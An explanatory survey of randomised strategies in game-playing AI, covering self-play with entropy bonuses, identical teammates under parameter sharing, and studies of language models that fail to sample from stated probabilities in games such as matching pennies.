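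Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, so he had good reason to look for a weakness. The match resembles the challenger test in Littman's soccer experiment, with a human expert as the challenger. Twenty games are too few to rule out a weakness that he missed. At the 2025 world championship, the program won 38 of 40 games against visitors to a demonstration.

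Players who studied the agent's games found its pieces hard to identify and its starting arrangements less predictable in structure than those of humans. It encloses its Flag in Bombs about two thirds of the time.

### How large a bonus

In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) trained PPO by self-play on a Chinese card game in which four players each try to empty their hand first. Training ran for 320,000 games on a laptop. With no entropy bonus, the policy grew steadily more deterministic. By the end it often gave more than 90 per cent of the probability to one action, even in the opening trick, where several plans are reasonable. Patwa then repeated the training with two sizes of bonus and tested each policy in 1,000 games against each of three kinds of scripted opponent. An average player would win 25 per cent of games.

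| Entropy weight | Wins against random players | Wins against greedy players | Wins against the strongest script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.4% | 58.2% | 37.1% |
| 0.05 | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| 0.10 | 87.0% | 60.3% | 39.7% |

The middle weight did best, but the differences are modest and each row comes from a single training run, so luck in training may explain part of them. The gap between the two positive weights is the less certain one. Scripted opponents also do not adapt, so the benefit may come from better exploration during training rather than from being harder to predict. The best weight in one game is a poor guide to the best weight in another, because programs scale their rewards differently.

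*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) applied a similar method to a real-time strategy game. In Generals.io, two players expand across a grid, see only the squares near their own territory and move simultaneously. The program trained against its current self, using PPO with an entropy bonus. The training omitted the extra penalty on step size, and regularising toward hand-made reference policies did not improve on the plain entropy bonus. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the program finished first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month trial and beat the two highest-rated humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

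Its developers question how much the exact schedule matters. Three different ways of reducing the learning rate and the bonus led to similar strength, and the developers suspect that the range of values matters more than the shape of the curve. They ran each schedule only once, so this is weak evidence against the ablations of Ataraxos, and each finding may be right for its own game.

They deployed a running average of the network's parameters instead of the last iterate. The average gives most weight to roughly the last 1,000 iterations. For the first few thousand iterations it was weaker than the latest network, because it still gave a lot of weight to the untrained parameters. From iteration 4,000 it was stronger at every checkpoint, by a mean of 65 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 59 per cent of games against the latest network. By iteration 39,000 the lead had fallen to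 32 points. Ataraxos uses the same kind of average, which in its tests was at least as strong as the latest network and varied less between training runs.

The guarantees for averaged strategies in poker do not cover averaging a network's parameters. Straka and colleagues suggest that parameter averaging smooths out abrupt changes and preserves defences against styles of play that the latest network no longer meets in training. They leave open whether it helps self-play in general or only in some games.

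## Identical teammates who must choose different tasks

Poker and Stratego players randomise because an opponent would exploit a predictable strategy. Two agents with the same goal and no opponent may also have to randomise if both must run the same policy and neither can tell which of the two it is.

### Two agents, two tasks

Suppose that there are two tasks, A and B, and each of two agents picks one without seeing the other's choice. Both earn 1 if they pick different tasks and 0 if they pick the same one. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this the XOR game. If the agents choose A with probabilities *p* and *q*, their expected payoff is the chance that they differ:

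*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

If one agent always picks A and the other always picks B, they earn 1. Both such arrangements are strict equilibria, because an agent that switched alone would choose the same task as its partner.

If both agents run the same policy, *q* equals *p* and the payoff becomes 2*p*(1 − *p*). Every deterministic policy has a payoff of 0, since the agents always pick the same task. The slope, 2 − 4*p*, is zero at *p* = ½, where the payoff reaches its maximum of ½, so the best common policy is to choose each task with equal probability.

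It is an equilibrium for both agents to toss a fair coin, even if they are free to use different policies, because when one agent tosses a fair coin, the other earns ½ on average whatever it does. But the game, like every team game with a shared reward, also has deterministic equilibria. Randomness is necessary only because the agents must share a policy, which rules those equilibria out.

### Nash's theorem on symmetric equilibria

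Nash also proved in 1951 that every finite game, including one with identical players, has a symmetric equilibrium. He defined a *symmetry* of a game as a relabelling of the pure strategies, and possibly of the players, that leaves the payoffs unchanged. An equilibrium is symmetric if no such relabelling changes it. In the task game, swapping the two agents is a symmetry, and so is swapping the names of the tasks.

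The proof reuses the map *T* from Nash's existence theorem, which raises the probability of actions that would have earned a higher payoff. At least one symmetric set of strategies always exists, since every player can choose evenly among all their actions. Any weighted average of two symmetric sets is also symmetric, so together they form a convex shape. *T* uses only probabilities and payoffs, never the names of players or actions, so relabelling before applying *T* gives the same result as relabelling afterwards. If a relabelling leaves a set of strategies *s* unchanged, it therefore leaves *T*(*s*) unchanged too, which means *T* never leads out of the shape. As in the first proof, *T* must then have a fixed point within the shape, and this is a symmetric equilibrium.

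The same argument works if we require only that the two agents act alike, so that *p* = *q*. Suppose both choose A with probability 0.8 and so earn 0.32. If one agent switched to always choosing B, it would earn 0.80, a gain of 0.48. Switching to always choosing A would earn it 0.20, which is no gain. *T* therefore lowers each agent's probability of A to 0.8/1.48, or about 0.54. The agents started with the same policy and faced the same payoffs, so they made the same adjustment and are still identical.

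### When the best common policy is an equilibrium

Nash's theorem guarantees that a symmetric equilibrium exists, but not that the best common policy is one. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) proved that it is one in games where all players receive the same payoff. Their result also covers common policies that are only locally best, meaning that the players can't improve them by all making the same small change. No player can gain by deviating alone from such a policy, however large the deviation.

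If identical teammates share a policy that is locally best, no player can gain by switching actions alone. Suppose one player could gain by switching to some action, and all *n* players shift a small probability ε to that action. The chance that this changes exactly one player's choice is about *n*ε, while the chance that it changes two or more is of order ε². A single change raises the payoff on average, and for small ε this gain outweighs any loss from multiple changes. The shift therefore improves the common policy, so that policy cannot have been locally best.

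If a team has reached a locally best common policy, retraining one member while the others stay fixed can't raise the team's reward, so any improvement requires at least two members to change.

Identical teammates can be in equilibrium without using the best policy they could share. Emmons and colleagues describe two self-driving taxis that can each drive people home or to work. If each group is so large that it needs both taxis, the payoff is 1 when the taxis choose the same trip and 0 otherwise. Having each taxi flip a fair coin is still an equilibrium, but it is the worst policy they could share.

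The best common policy can also be deterministic. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if all choose action *a*, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*. Robots that share a policy can achieve that split at most 39 per cent of the time, so they do better by all choosing *a*.

Emmons and colleagues also asked whether a locally best common policy stays locally best once the players may differ. They proved that it does if and only if it is deterministic, apart from degenerate games, such as those in which mixing makes no difference to the payoff. In the task game, let *x* = *p* − ½ and *y* = *q* − ½. The payoff is then

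½ − 2*xy*

If both agents favour the same task, *xy* is positive and their expected payoff falls. If they favour different tasks, *xy* is negative and their expected payoff rises. Choosing by a fair coin flip is therefore a maximum if the agents must change their policies together, but only a saddle point if they can change them separately.

To estimate how often the best common policy is mixed, and therefore unstable, researchers generated games with two to five players and two to five actions and searched for the best policy that all players could share. With random payoffs, the best one they found was mixed in 36 to 60 per cent of games, depending on size. In games whose payoffs were highest when everybody chose the same action, it was always deterministic. Real team problems may resemble either kind, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

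### Parameter sharing

Learning agents on a team often have the same policy because of *parameter sharing*, in which a single neural network chooses every agent's actions and learns from all their experience. This keeps the number of parameters small and gives the network more data. In *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out that parameter sharing amounts to requiring all the agents' parameters to be equal. So two agents that observe the same thing have the same action probabilities.

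Making teammates share a policy can greatly reduce a team's reward. In one game, an even number *n* of agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the reverse, and 0 otherwise. If every agent independently chooses 0 with the same probability *p*, each winning combination has probability (*p*(1 − *p*))^(*n*/2), which is at most 1/2ⁿ. The best shared policy therefore has an expected reward of 2/2ⁿ, whereas separate policies can earn 1.

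The loss is this large partly because the reward depends on which agents choose 0. If any even split counted, the shared coin would do much better. The table compares these two rules with the *n*-agent version of the task game that Fu and colleagues use, in which each of *n* agents must pick a different task out of *n*. The best shared policy in that game picks a task uniformly at random and earns *n*!/*n*ⁿ.

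| Agents | Only two fixed splits win | Any even split wins | All must pick different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.246 | 0.0004 |

In some teams, identical agents do as well as specialists. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, studied agents that divide their effort between tasks. Suppose there are two tasks and the team earns the average score across them. If a task's score is the largest effort by any one agent, two specialists earn 1 and two identical agents earn ½. If the score is the smallest effort, because the task needs everybody, specialists have no advantage.

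### Separate learners leave the coin

With separate policies, gradient learners move away from the fair coin flip. The slope of the payoff is −2*y* for the agent with probability *p* and −2*x* for its partner. With steps of size *h*, the gap between them, *x* − *y*, grows by a factor of 1 + 2*h* per step, while the sum *x* + *y* shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*h*. Starting from 0.5005 and 0.4995 with *h* = 0.1, the agents reach a deterministic equilibrium after 38 steps, and the tiny initial difference decides which one. If the difference is exactly zero, as it always is when the agents share parameters, exact gradient steps lead both to the fair coin flip.

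Learners in matching pennies circle this same equilibrium instead of settling on a pure one, although an agent at the equilibrium can't tell the two games apart. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) proved in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that in potential games, which include all teams with a shared reward, every mixed equilibrium is a saddle of the potential unless the potential has zero curvature there in every direction. The potential is linear in each player's own probabilities, so it has no curvature when only one player's probabilities change. If it curves downwards for some joint change, it must therefore curve upwards for another. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) similarly shows that in games with many states, strict equilibria are local peaks of the potential, and equilibria in which every agent mixes over all its actions are saddles.

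Piliouras and colleagues also showed that such equilibria can be worth little. When players choose among identical resources that become worse as more players use them, the fully mixed equilibrium gives each player exactly the payoff that a safe strategy would guarantee against opponents who independently tried to harm that player. Likewise, an agent that tosses a coin in the task game earns ½ on average even if its partner is trying to collide with it.

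Fu and colleagues proved that separate policy-gradient learners can reach an optimal policy in the task game. Separate networks don't help the many Q-learning methods for teams that use *value decomposition*, which gives each agent its own Q-values and requires the best joint action to consist of each agent's individually best action. No choice of Q-values can represent the task game under this requirement. If an agent's two Q-values differ, only one of its actions can be part of a best joint action, although both should be. If both agents' values are tied, all four joint actions count as equally good, including the two that earn nothing.

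### Entropy holds the agents together

An entropy bonus pushes agents that learn separately back toward a 50/50 choice. If each agent's entropy has weight α and learning steps are very small, the gap between their probabilities, *x* − *y*, changes near 50/50 at the rate (2 − 4α)(*x* − *y*). The gap grows if α is below ½ and shrinks if it is above. With α = 0.25, the agents settle at 97.9 and 2.1 per cent and earn 0.96; with α = 0.4, they settle at 85.5 and 14.5 per cent and earn 0.75. From α = ½ upwards, 50/50 is the only resting point.

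For a team trained and used together, this is a pure loss. But an agent may have to work with partners from a different training run. If two pairs learn the task game separately, each settles on one of the two arrangements by chance. An agent from one pair and an agent from the other then collide half the time, so on average they do no better than two players choosing by coin flip. In other games, agents that learned their conventions separately do worse together than agents following a symmetric policy. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, give an example with three actions. Two players earn 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, and lose 2 if they choose one of each. They earn 1 if either chooses the third. Players from separately trained pairs that settled on the first or second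 action average 0, whereas players who always choose the third earn 1 with any partner.

Forkel and colleagues proved that entropy has this effect across cooperative games with hidden information, known as Dec-POMDPs, when policies are stored as tables. If the weight on the entropy bonus is above some finite value, learners that follow the exact gradient in infinitely small steps reach the same joint policy from any starting point, and that policy respects every symmetry of the game. In games with one round, a large enough bonus gives the objective a single peak. Any symmetry must map that peak to itself, so the policy there is symmetric.

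In longer games, the result depends on which entropy bonus the program uses. The standard bonus rewards an agent for randomness in its current choice. A variant also rewards randomness that the choice makes possible later, so agents may break a symmetry to reach a position with many equivalent options. An earlier version of the paper extended the theorem to gradients estimated from samples, but the researchers found a mistake in that part of the proof and now only conjecture that the extension holds.

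They tested the idea in Hanabi, a card game in which teammates see one another's cards but not their own, and can give only limited hints. The maximum score is 25. After training, each agent always took its most probable action. Each row of the table gives average scores from four training runs, both for partners from the same run and for partners from different runs.

| Players | Entropy weight | Same run | Different runs |
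|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |

The higher weight lowered scores within a run by at most 0.28 points and made separately trained agents almost fully compatible. With two players, the result beat methods designed for this purpose, whose best score was 24.30.

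The Hanabi agents end up deterministic because their different observations already distinguish them. In the task game, agents with a shared network would always choose the same task if each took its most probable action. For example, if training left the probability of A at 0.501, both would always choose A and earn 0.

High entropy can also prevent good cooperation. In Forkel and colleagues' signalling game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which, and the team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off, but no convention links the light to either animal. She can also give up some points to show Bob the pet, and either player can stop the game for a reward of 1. When showing the pet takes away 3 points, a high entropy weight leads the agents to show it and guess correctly, for a total of 7. When it takes away 8, showing the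 pet would still leave 2, but Bob's guesses are so random during training that Alice learns to stop the game for 1. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, agents from different runs became compatible only at weights so high that they learned little.

### Telling teammates apart

The simplest way to break the symmetry within a team is to give each agent a label as an extra input. One shared network can then represent "agent 1 does A and agent 2 does B". Fu and colleagues tested this in a grid game where two agents must cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions, so one has to wait. Agents with labels and agents with separate networks both reached the best possible score, −0.48. A shared network without labels scored −0.64, and two value-decomposition methods scored −1.18 and −1.48.

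Labels do not always work as well in practice. In *HyperMARL*, Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) trained agents on two repeated games, one that rewards agents for choosing different actions and one that rewards them for choosing the same action. The average rewards over ten runs were as follows:

| Game | Agents | Separate networks | Shared network | Shared network with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
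| Different actions | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Different actions | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Identical actions | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Identical actions | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Sharing a network thus helps greatly when agents should act alike, which separate networks do poorly in large teams. Tessera and colleagues traced the weakness of agent labels to conflicting updates. When two agents see the same thing but should act differently, an update that helps one tends to undo the other's progress. Giving the network only the label, without observations, nearly eliminated the conflict and raised rewards in the game that requires different actions. Since most tasks need observations, they instead trained a second network that turns each label into a separate set of weights. Across 22 scenarios with up to 30 agents, this performed competitively with six other methods.

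The networks in the table had a single layer and the training method was basic, so a stronger learner might make better use of labels. Fu and colleagues found that labels matched or beat plain sharing in nearly all of ten scenarios from the video game StarCraft. In one, agents with labels won 89 per cent of games, against 35 per cent for plain sharing and 44 per cent for separate networks. Separate networks did badly in some scenarios with many agents, winning 13 per cent of games in one where both kinds of sharing won over 90 per cent.

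Private observations can also break the symmetry, but only if they are related. Suppose each agent sees its own independent random number and picks A if the number is below one half. Each agent's rule is deterministic, but its partner can predict its choice no better than a fair coin flip, so the team earns ½, much as in Harsanyi's purification. If the observations differ in a coordinated way, a deterministic common policy can earn 1. For example, two taxis that can see both positions can share the rule that the nearer one goes to the station. Amir and colleagues found that as they gave agents richer observations, the advantage of teams with separate policies disappeared, because identical networks could behave differently.

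Communication also works, but identical agents with the same information will send identical messages unless they randomise. Suppose each sends a random bit. If the bits differ, the agent that sent 1 takes task A and the other takes task B. If the bits match, each picks a task by coin toss, and they choose different tasks half the time. Their expected payoff is ¾, or 0.94 if they can exchange bits up to three times before resorting to coin tosses.

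If the agents can act in a known order, they can coordinate using *auto-regressive* policies, in which each agent sees the actions that earlier agents have chosen in the same step. With two agents, the first can choose a task by coin toss and the second takes the other, so the team always earns 1 and uses both solutions equally often. Fu and colleagues found that, with four agents and four tasks, these policies learned all 24 winning combinations, whereas separate learners always settled on one. However, the agents must broadcast their actions during play, and training is slower than with separate policies, particularly in large teams.

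## Language models asked to randomise

A language model is a neural network that writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program draws one at random using those probabilities. This randomness makes language models seem well suited to mixed strategies, and people increasingly leave strategic decisions to agents built on them.

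To play a mixed strategy, a player has to choose the right probabilities and then draw each action unpredictably according to them. Poker programs learn only to choose the probabilities, because a random-number generator draws the actions. A language model that answers in words has to do both, and it can fail at either.

### Why random sampling can give fixed answers

The network gives each possible next token a score, called a *logit*. A token with score *z* gets a probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the *temperature*. Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and raising it spreads probability more evenly. An entropy bonus leads to policies of the same form, with payoffs in place of logits. However, a logit reflects what the network learned to write, not what an action would earn.

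When a language model chooses between heads and tails at a temperature of 1, equal scores for the two answers give a 50/50 split, and a gap of 1 gives a 73/27 split. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick options with stated probabilities and recorded its scores. The gap between its top two scores ranged from 3.75 to more than 16. With a gap of 14 at a temperature of 1, the second answer comes up about once in 1.2 million draws. Turning that gap into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting is 2.

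A model that reasons before answering samples many tokens first, which could make its answer vary. But if every sampled line of reasoning reaches the same conclusion, the answer still won't vary.

### Following stated probabilities

The simplest test gives the model the probabilities and asks it only to sample from them. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, told models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, and sent each request 100 times. When the target was 45 per cent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" only twice. Its rate was close to zero for targets below 50 per cent and close to 100 per cent for targets above it, and raising the temperature to 2 made almost no difference. Seven other models behaved the same way, and even a 49 per cent target produced almost no "1" answers.

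The models can state the right probabilities, but their answers do not follow them. Jang and colleagues measured the distance between two distributions as the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. Over five tasks, the average distance between GPT-4o's single answers and the target was at least 0.43 under each of eight prompts. When it wrote out the probabilities in one reply, the distance was 0.03. It did no better without a stated target. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 per cent of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52 per cent.

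*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reports the same gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it, and tries to narrow it with a prompt based on rejection sampling, a method that proposes values and keeps only some of them. The bias also depends on the language of the prompt. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models toss a nearly fair coin when asked in one language and almost always give the same side in another.

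The most careful test of whether language models can follow stated probabilities is *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026). It covers three models with public parameters (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Foster asked each model to choose between two letters with nine different probabilities, from 1/100 to 99/100, and rotated the letters and their order because models often favour a particular letter or whichever option comes first.

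A player who always took the more likely letter, and split evenly when the two were equally likely, would miss the nine targets by 15.4 percentage points on average. With reasoning switched on, the six models' average errors ranged from 15.5 to 18.7 points. Four of the models never chose the less likely letter when the probabilities were unequal. Reasoning raised Qwen3.8's average error from 9.1 points to 18.4.

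A higher temperature helped only a little. When Qwen3.8 answered without reasoning, raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1 cut its error from 17.6 points to 9.1. Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter at any usable temperature, and at a temperature of 2, a fifth of its replies were invalid.

Showing the models their earlier choices brought their frequencies closer to the target, but the choices were easy to predict. With a target of one half, five of the six models came within about five percentage points of it, but they switched letters in 80 to 99 per cent of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-decision sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas a fair coin would produce about 12 such sequences out of 48. In matching pennies, an opponent who expected a switch each time would win most rounds.

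### A prize that should not change the mix

To test whether models can choose the right probabilities, Foster used a version of matching pennies that Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had tested on people. The row player wants to match and the column player wants to differ. Each cell gives the row player's prize and then the column player's, as multiples of a base prize of $10, $100 or $1,000.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
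|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | *k*, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

The multiplier *k* is 2, 4 or 8. It affects only the row player's prize, so by the indifference principle the row player should choose Top half the time whatever *k* is. The column player should choose Left with probability 1/*k*, which makes Top and Bottom equally good for the row player.

The models did the reverse. With *k* = 8, the six reasoning models chose Top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of their replies as row player, and 96 per cent of Goeree and Holt's human subjects also chose Top. An opponent who expects Top will always play Right, so with a base prize of $100, a row player who always picks Top earns $100, compared with $187.50 at equilibrium.

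Foster read 68 replies in full. All 48 from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku worked out an equilibrium mix, almost always correctly, and then settled on one action, so ignorance of the theory does not explain these choices. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, added "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top. Some replies for the column player chose Right because it had the larger equilibrium probability, mistaking how often to play an action for a reason to choose it. Others reasoned that both actions gave the column player the same payoff and picked Left because it raised the two players' combined earnings.

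This reasoning is partly sound, because a fixed choice does a player no harm until the opponent can predict it, and the prompt described a single game with a stranger.

Gemini based its choices in the two roles on contradictory predictions. As row player, it usually predicted that the column player would choose Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As column player, it predicted that the row player would try for the large prize, and so chose Right. Some of its replies named Goeree and Holt, so its choices may partly reflect accounts of the original experiment in its training data.

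A player can choose each action about half the time without randomising. With *k* = 2, neither action looks better, and the reasoning models mostly chose whichever came first in the prompt. As row player, Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies. Its overall share of Top was exactly 50 per cent only because Foster had listed Top first in half of the prompts.

### Supplying the random numbers

Foster then offered the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. The prompt let the models decide whether to use it and how to turn the number into a choice. When the task stated the probabilities, the models used the tool in almost every decision, and their average errors fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points. Chance alone would produce errors of 1.3 to 2.5 points in samples of these sizes, so the tool nearly solved the problem of choosing at the stated probabilities.

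It did not solve the selection problem. The table shows how often each model used the tool in the game when *k* was 8, and how often it then chose Top as row player. The last two columns give the extra profit an opponent could make, as a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all versions of the game.

| Model | Used the tool | Top without tool | Top with tool | Opponent's gain without tool | Opponent's gain with tool |
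|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 95.0% | 55.0% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 97.5% | 58.3% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 93% | 96.9% | 52.8% | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 56% | 99.4% | 73.7% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 98.9% | 78.1% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 2% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Equilibrium | | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Gemma 4 used the tool in 98 per cent of decisions when *k* was 2, but hardly ever when one action carried a large prize. Nemotron used the tool nearly every time, but with the wrong probabilities. As column player, it chose Left in 31 per cent of replies when *k* was 8, compared with 12.5 per cent at equilibrium.

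To estimate the opponent's gain, Foster split the replies to each prompt into two halves, found the opponent's best fixed action against one half and measured what it earned against the other. With the tool available, four of the six models were still exploitable, by about 4 to 14 per cent. The gains against Haiku and Luna were not statistically distinguishable from zero. But Luna's estimate is almost the same as Qwen3.8's, and Foster collected four times as many replies from Qwen3.8, so Luna's result may differ in significance only because its sample was smaller.

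When the right mix is known, Foster recommends giving the model the probabilities and a tool for sampling from them. Yang and Zhang found that models produced the right frequencies when asked to write code that draws the answer, but note that a model may not recognise when a more complicated problem calls for such code.

### Recognising when to randomise

Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, also supplied the randomness, to test whether models recognise the need for it. He based the game on the Chinese story of Tian Ji, who won a series of horse races by choosing which of his horses to run against each of his opponent's. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In each of seven rounds, both players secretly pick an unused horse. The faster horse earns its player a point, and the players split the point if the speeds are equal.

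Picking at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. If one player does this, the horses are paired at random whatever the other player does, so all the other player's strategies do equally well. By symmetry, neither side has an advantage.

In every round, each model privately received a randomly chosen suggestion of which horse to run, which it could follow or ignore. Five models from 2025 played ten tournaments against one another and against themselves, under three versions of the prompt. Yang measured how much better the choices fitted a player who usually followed the suggestion than one who ignored it. The two weaker models followed their own patterns whatever the prompt. One of them always ran its fastest horse early and never adapted.

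The stronger models followed the random suggestions when the prompt stated that uniform random play was the equilibrium and that the opponent was also strong. Against weaker opponents they went back to fixed plans that exploited the opponent's habits, which is sensible against a predictable player. When the prompt included the story of Tian Ji and encouraged clever planning, even strong models sometimes became predictable. The reasoning of OpenAI's o4-mini first identified random play as the probable equilibrium, then rejected that conclusion.

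The clearest randomising came from models that had just read the answer, so the experiment tests whether models follow advice more than whether they recognise the need to randomise. Foster's results suggest that models recognise this need mainly when the actions look alike. All six models used the tool in nearly every decision when *k* was 2, but four used it less when the prizes became unequal, even though the row player's equilibrium mix had not changed.

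### Many copies, one habit

Copies of one language model have the same parameters, like teammates that share a network. Given the same prompt, they compute the same probabilities for every token, so only the random draws can make their answers differ. If one token scores far higher than the rest, the copies will almost always choose it.

Foster measured how often two separate replies to the same prompt agreed. Two row players who independently choose between two actions with equal probability agree half the time. Without the tool, and with *k* = 8, two copies of the same reasoning model agreed in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model. With the tool, the rate fell to about half for Haiku, Luna and Nemotron but was still 98 per cent for Gemma 4. An opponent could therefore study one copy and use what it learned against another it had never met. Whether opponents do this is not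 yet known.

People with fixed habits are harder to exploit in this way, because their habits differ. Harsanyi's purification also relies on private differences between players, and copies of a model that read the same prompt have none. Varying the prompt creates some. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer opinion surveys in the role of people with different backgrounds. It gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57 per cent of the person-question pairs they retested. Shuffling the answer options and rephrasing the questions from call to call brought the overall distribution of answers 21 per cent closer to that of real respondents. In a game, this would help only if the opponent did not know which version of the prompt a copy had received.

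Models from different companies can share a habit too, as all six did in choosing Top. Other habits vary between models. When Jang and colleagues asked five other models for a random number up to 100, each favoured a different one: 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

### Where the failure comes from

Yang and Zhang suspect that the cause is training on questions with one right answer. If only the correct answer earns a reward, a model gains nothing by sometimes giving another. This is plausible, but they tested only finished models and could not compare a model before and after such training.

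Jang and colleagues compared models before and after *instruction tuning*, the further training that turns a *base model*, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows requests. In three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they measured the average distance from five target distributions. The distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. A Qwen model that had received a great deal of further training on text other than instructions had a distance of 0.17. When the researchers applied only part of the parameter change that instruction tuning makes, the errors grew with the fraction applied.

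This is good evidence that instruction tuning causes much of the problem in small models. But the base models were also unreliable, each failing on two of the five targets. Nobody has made the same comparison for the largest models.

The results fit Yang and Zhang's explanation less well. The developers of OLMo-2 published the model after each stage of its training, so Jang and colleagues could test every version. The distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after it had learned to imitate example replies, 0.41 after training on preferences between replies, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Yang and Zhang blame the kind of training used in that last stage, which added the least. Mistral's tuning, as publicly described, involved no reinforcement learning. Training on checkable answers may still increase the distance, but most of the increase in OLMo-2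 came earlier.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, looked inside the network for a mechanism that suppresses equilibrium play. They studied the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. When asked for a move without reasoning, three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round, while the smaller Llama-3-8B nearly always defected. In the prompts used to examine Llama-3-8B layer by layer, the network favoured defection for about the first three quarters of its depth. The probability of cooperation then rose to 95 per cent near the end and finished at 39 per cent. By adjusting one direction in the network's internal activity, they could move that final probability anywhere from 0 to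 93 per cent.

This mechanism determines which pure action the model takes. The only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is for both players to defect, so the game needs no mixing. The effect also depends on vocabulary, since renaming the actions Circle and Square stopped the larger models from cooperating every time. Adjusting the same direction did not control play in matching pennies, so the mechanism does little to explain why models fail to mix.

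Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had language models play repeated matching pennies, with a prompt that stated the 50/50 mixture. The larger models came very close to equal frequencies when they answered without reasoning, but they did it by alternating, and when two different models met, one side could gain up to 64 points over 50 rounds. The study also included twelve randomly generated games whose only equilibrium is mixed, with neutral names for the actions. None of the four models came near equilibrium in any of them.

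### Training models to mix

Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to read a random payoff table for a two-player zero-sum game and write down each player's equilibrium mix as probabilities. A program can score the answer exactly by adding the exploitability of the two mixes.

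One version of the model learned by copying a solver's answers, and another was rewarded only for low exploitability. Both trained on games with two or three actions per player. The table gives the percentage of new games in which the best of four attempts had an exploitability below 0.10, after dividing payoffs by twice their range. The second row is for a rule that always takes the action with the best worst-case payoff and so never randomises.

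| Method | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 34 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Best worst case, no mixing | 72 | 74 | 28 | 10 |
| Copying a solver | 100 | 97 | 61 | 32 |
| Reward for low exploitability | 85 | 66 | 37 | 18 |

The rule that never mixes does well on the smallest games because about two thirds of random 2×2 games have a pure equilibrium. The larger games test mixing better, and there the advantage of training depends on counting the best of four attempts. On the first attempt alone, the solver-trained model succeeded in 33 per cent of the 5×5 games and the reward-trained model in 21 per cent, so the reward-trained model did worse than the rule that never mixes. Its results also varied widely across three training runs, with best-of-four scores of 58, 40 and 14 per cent.

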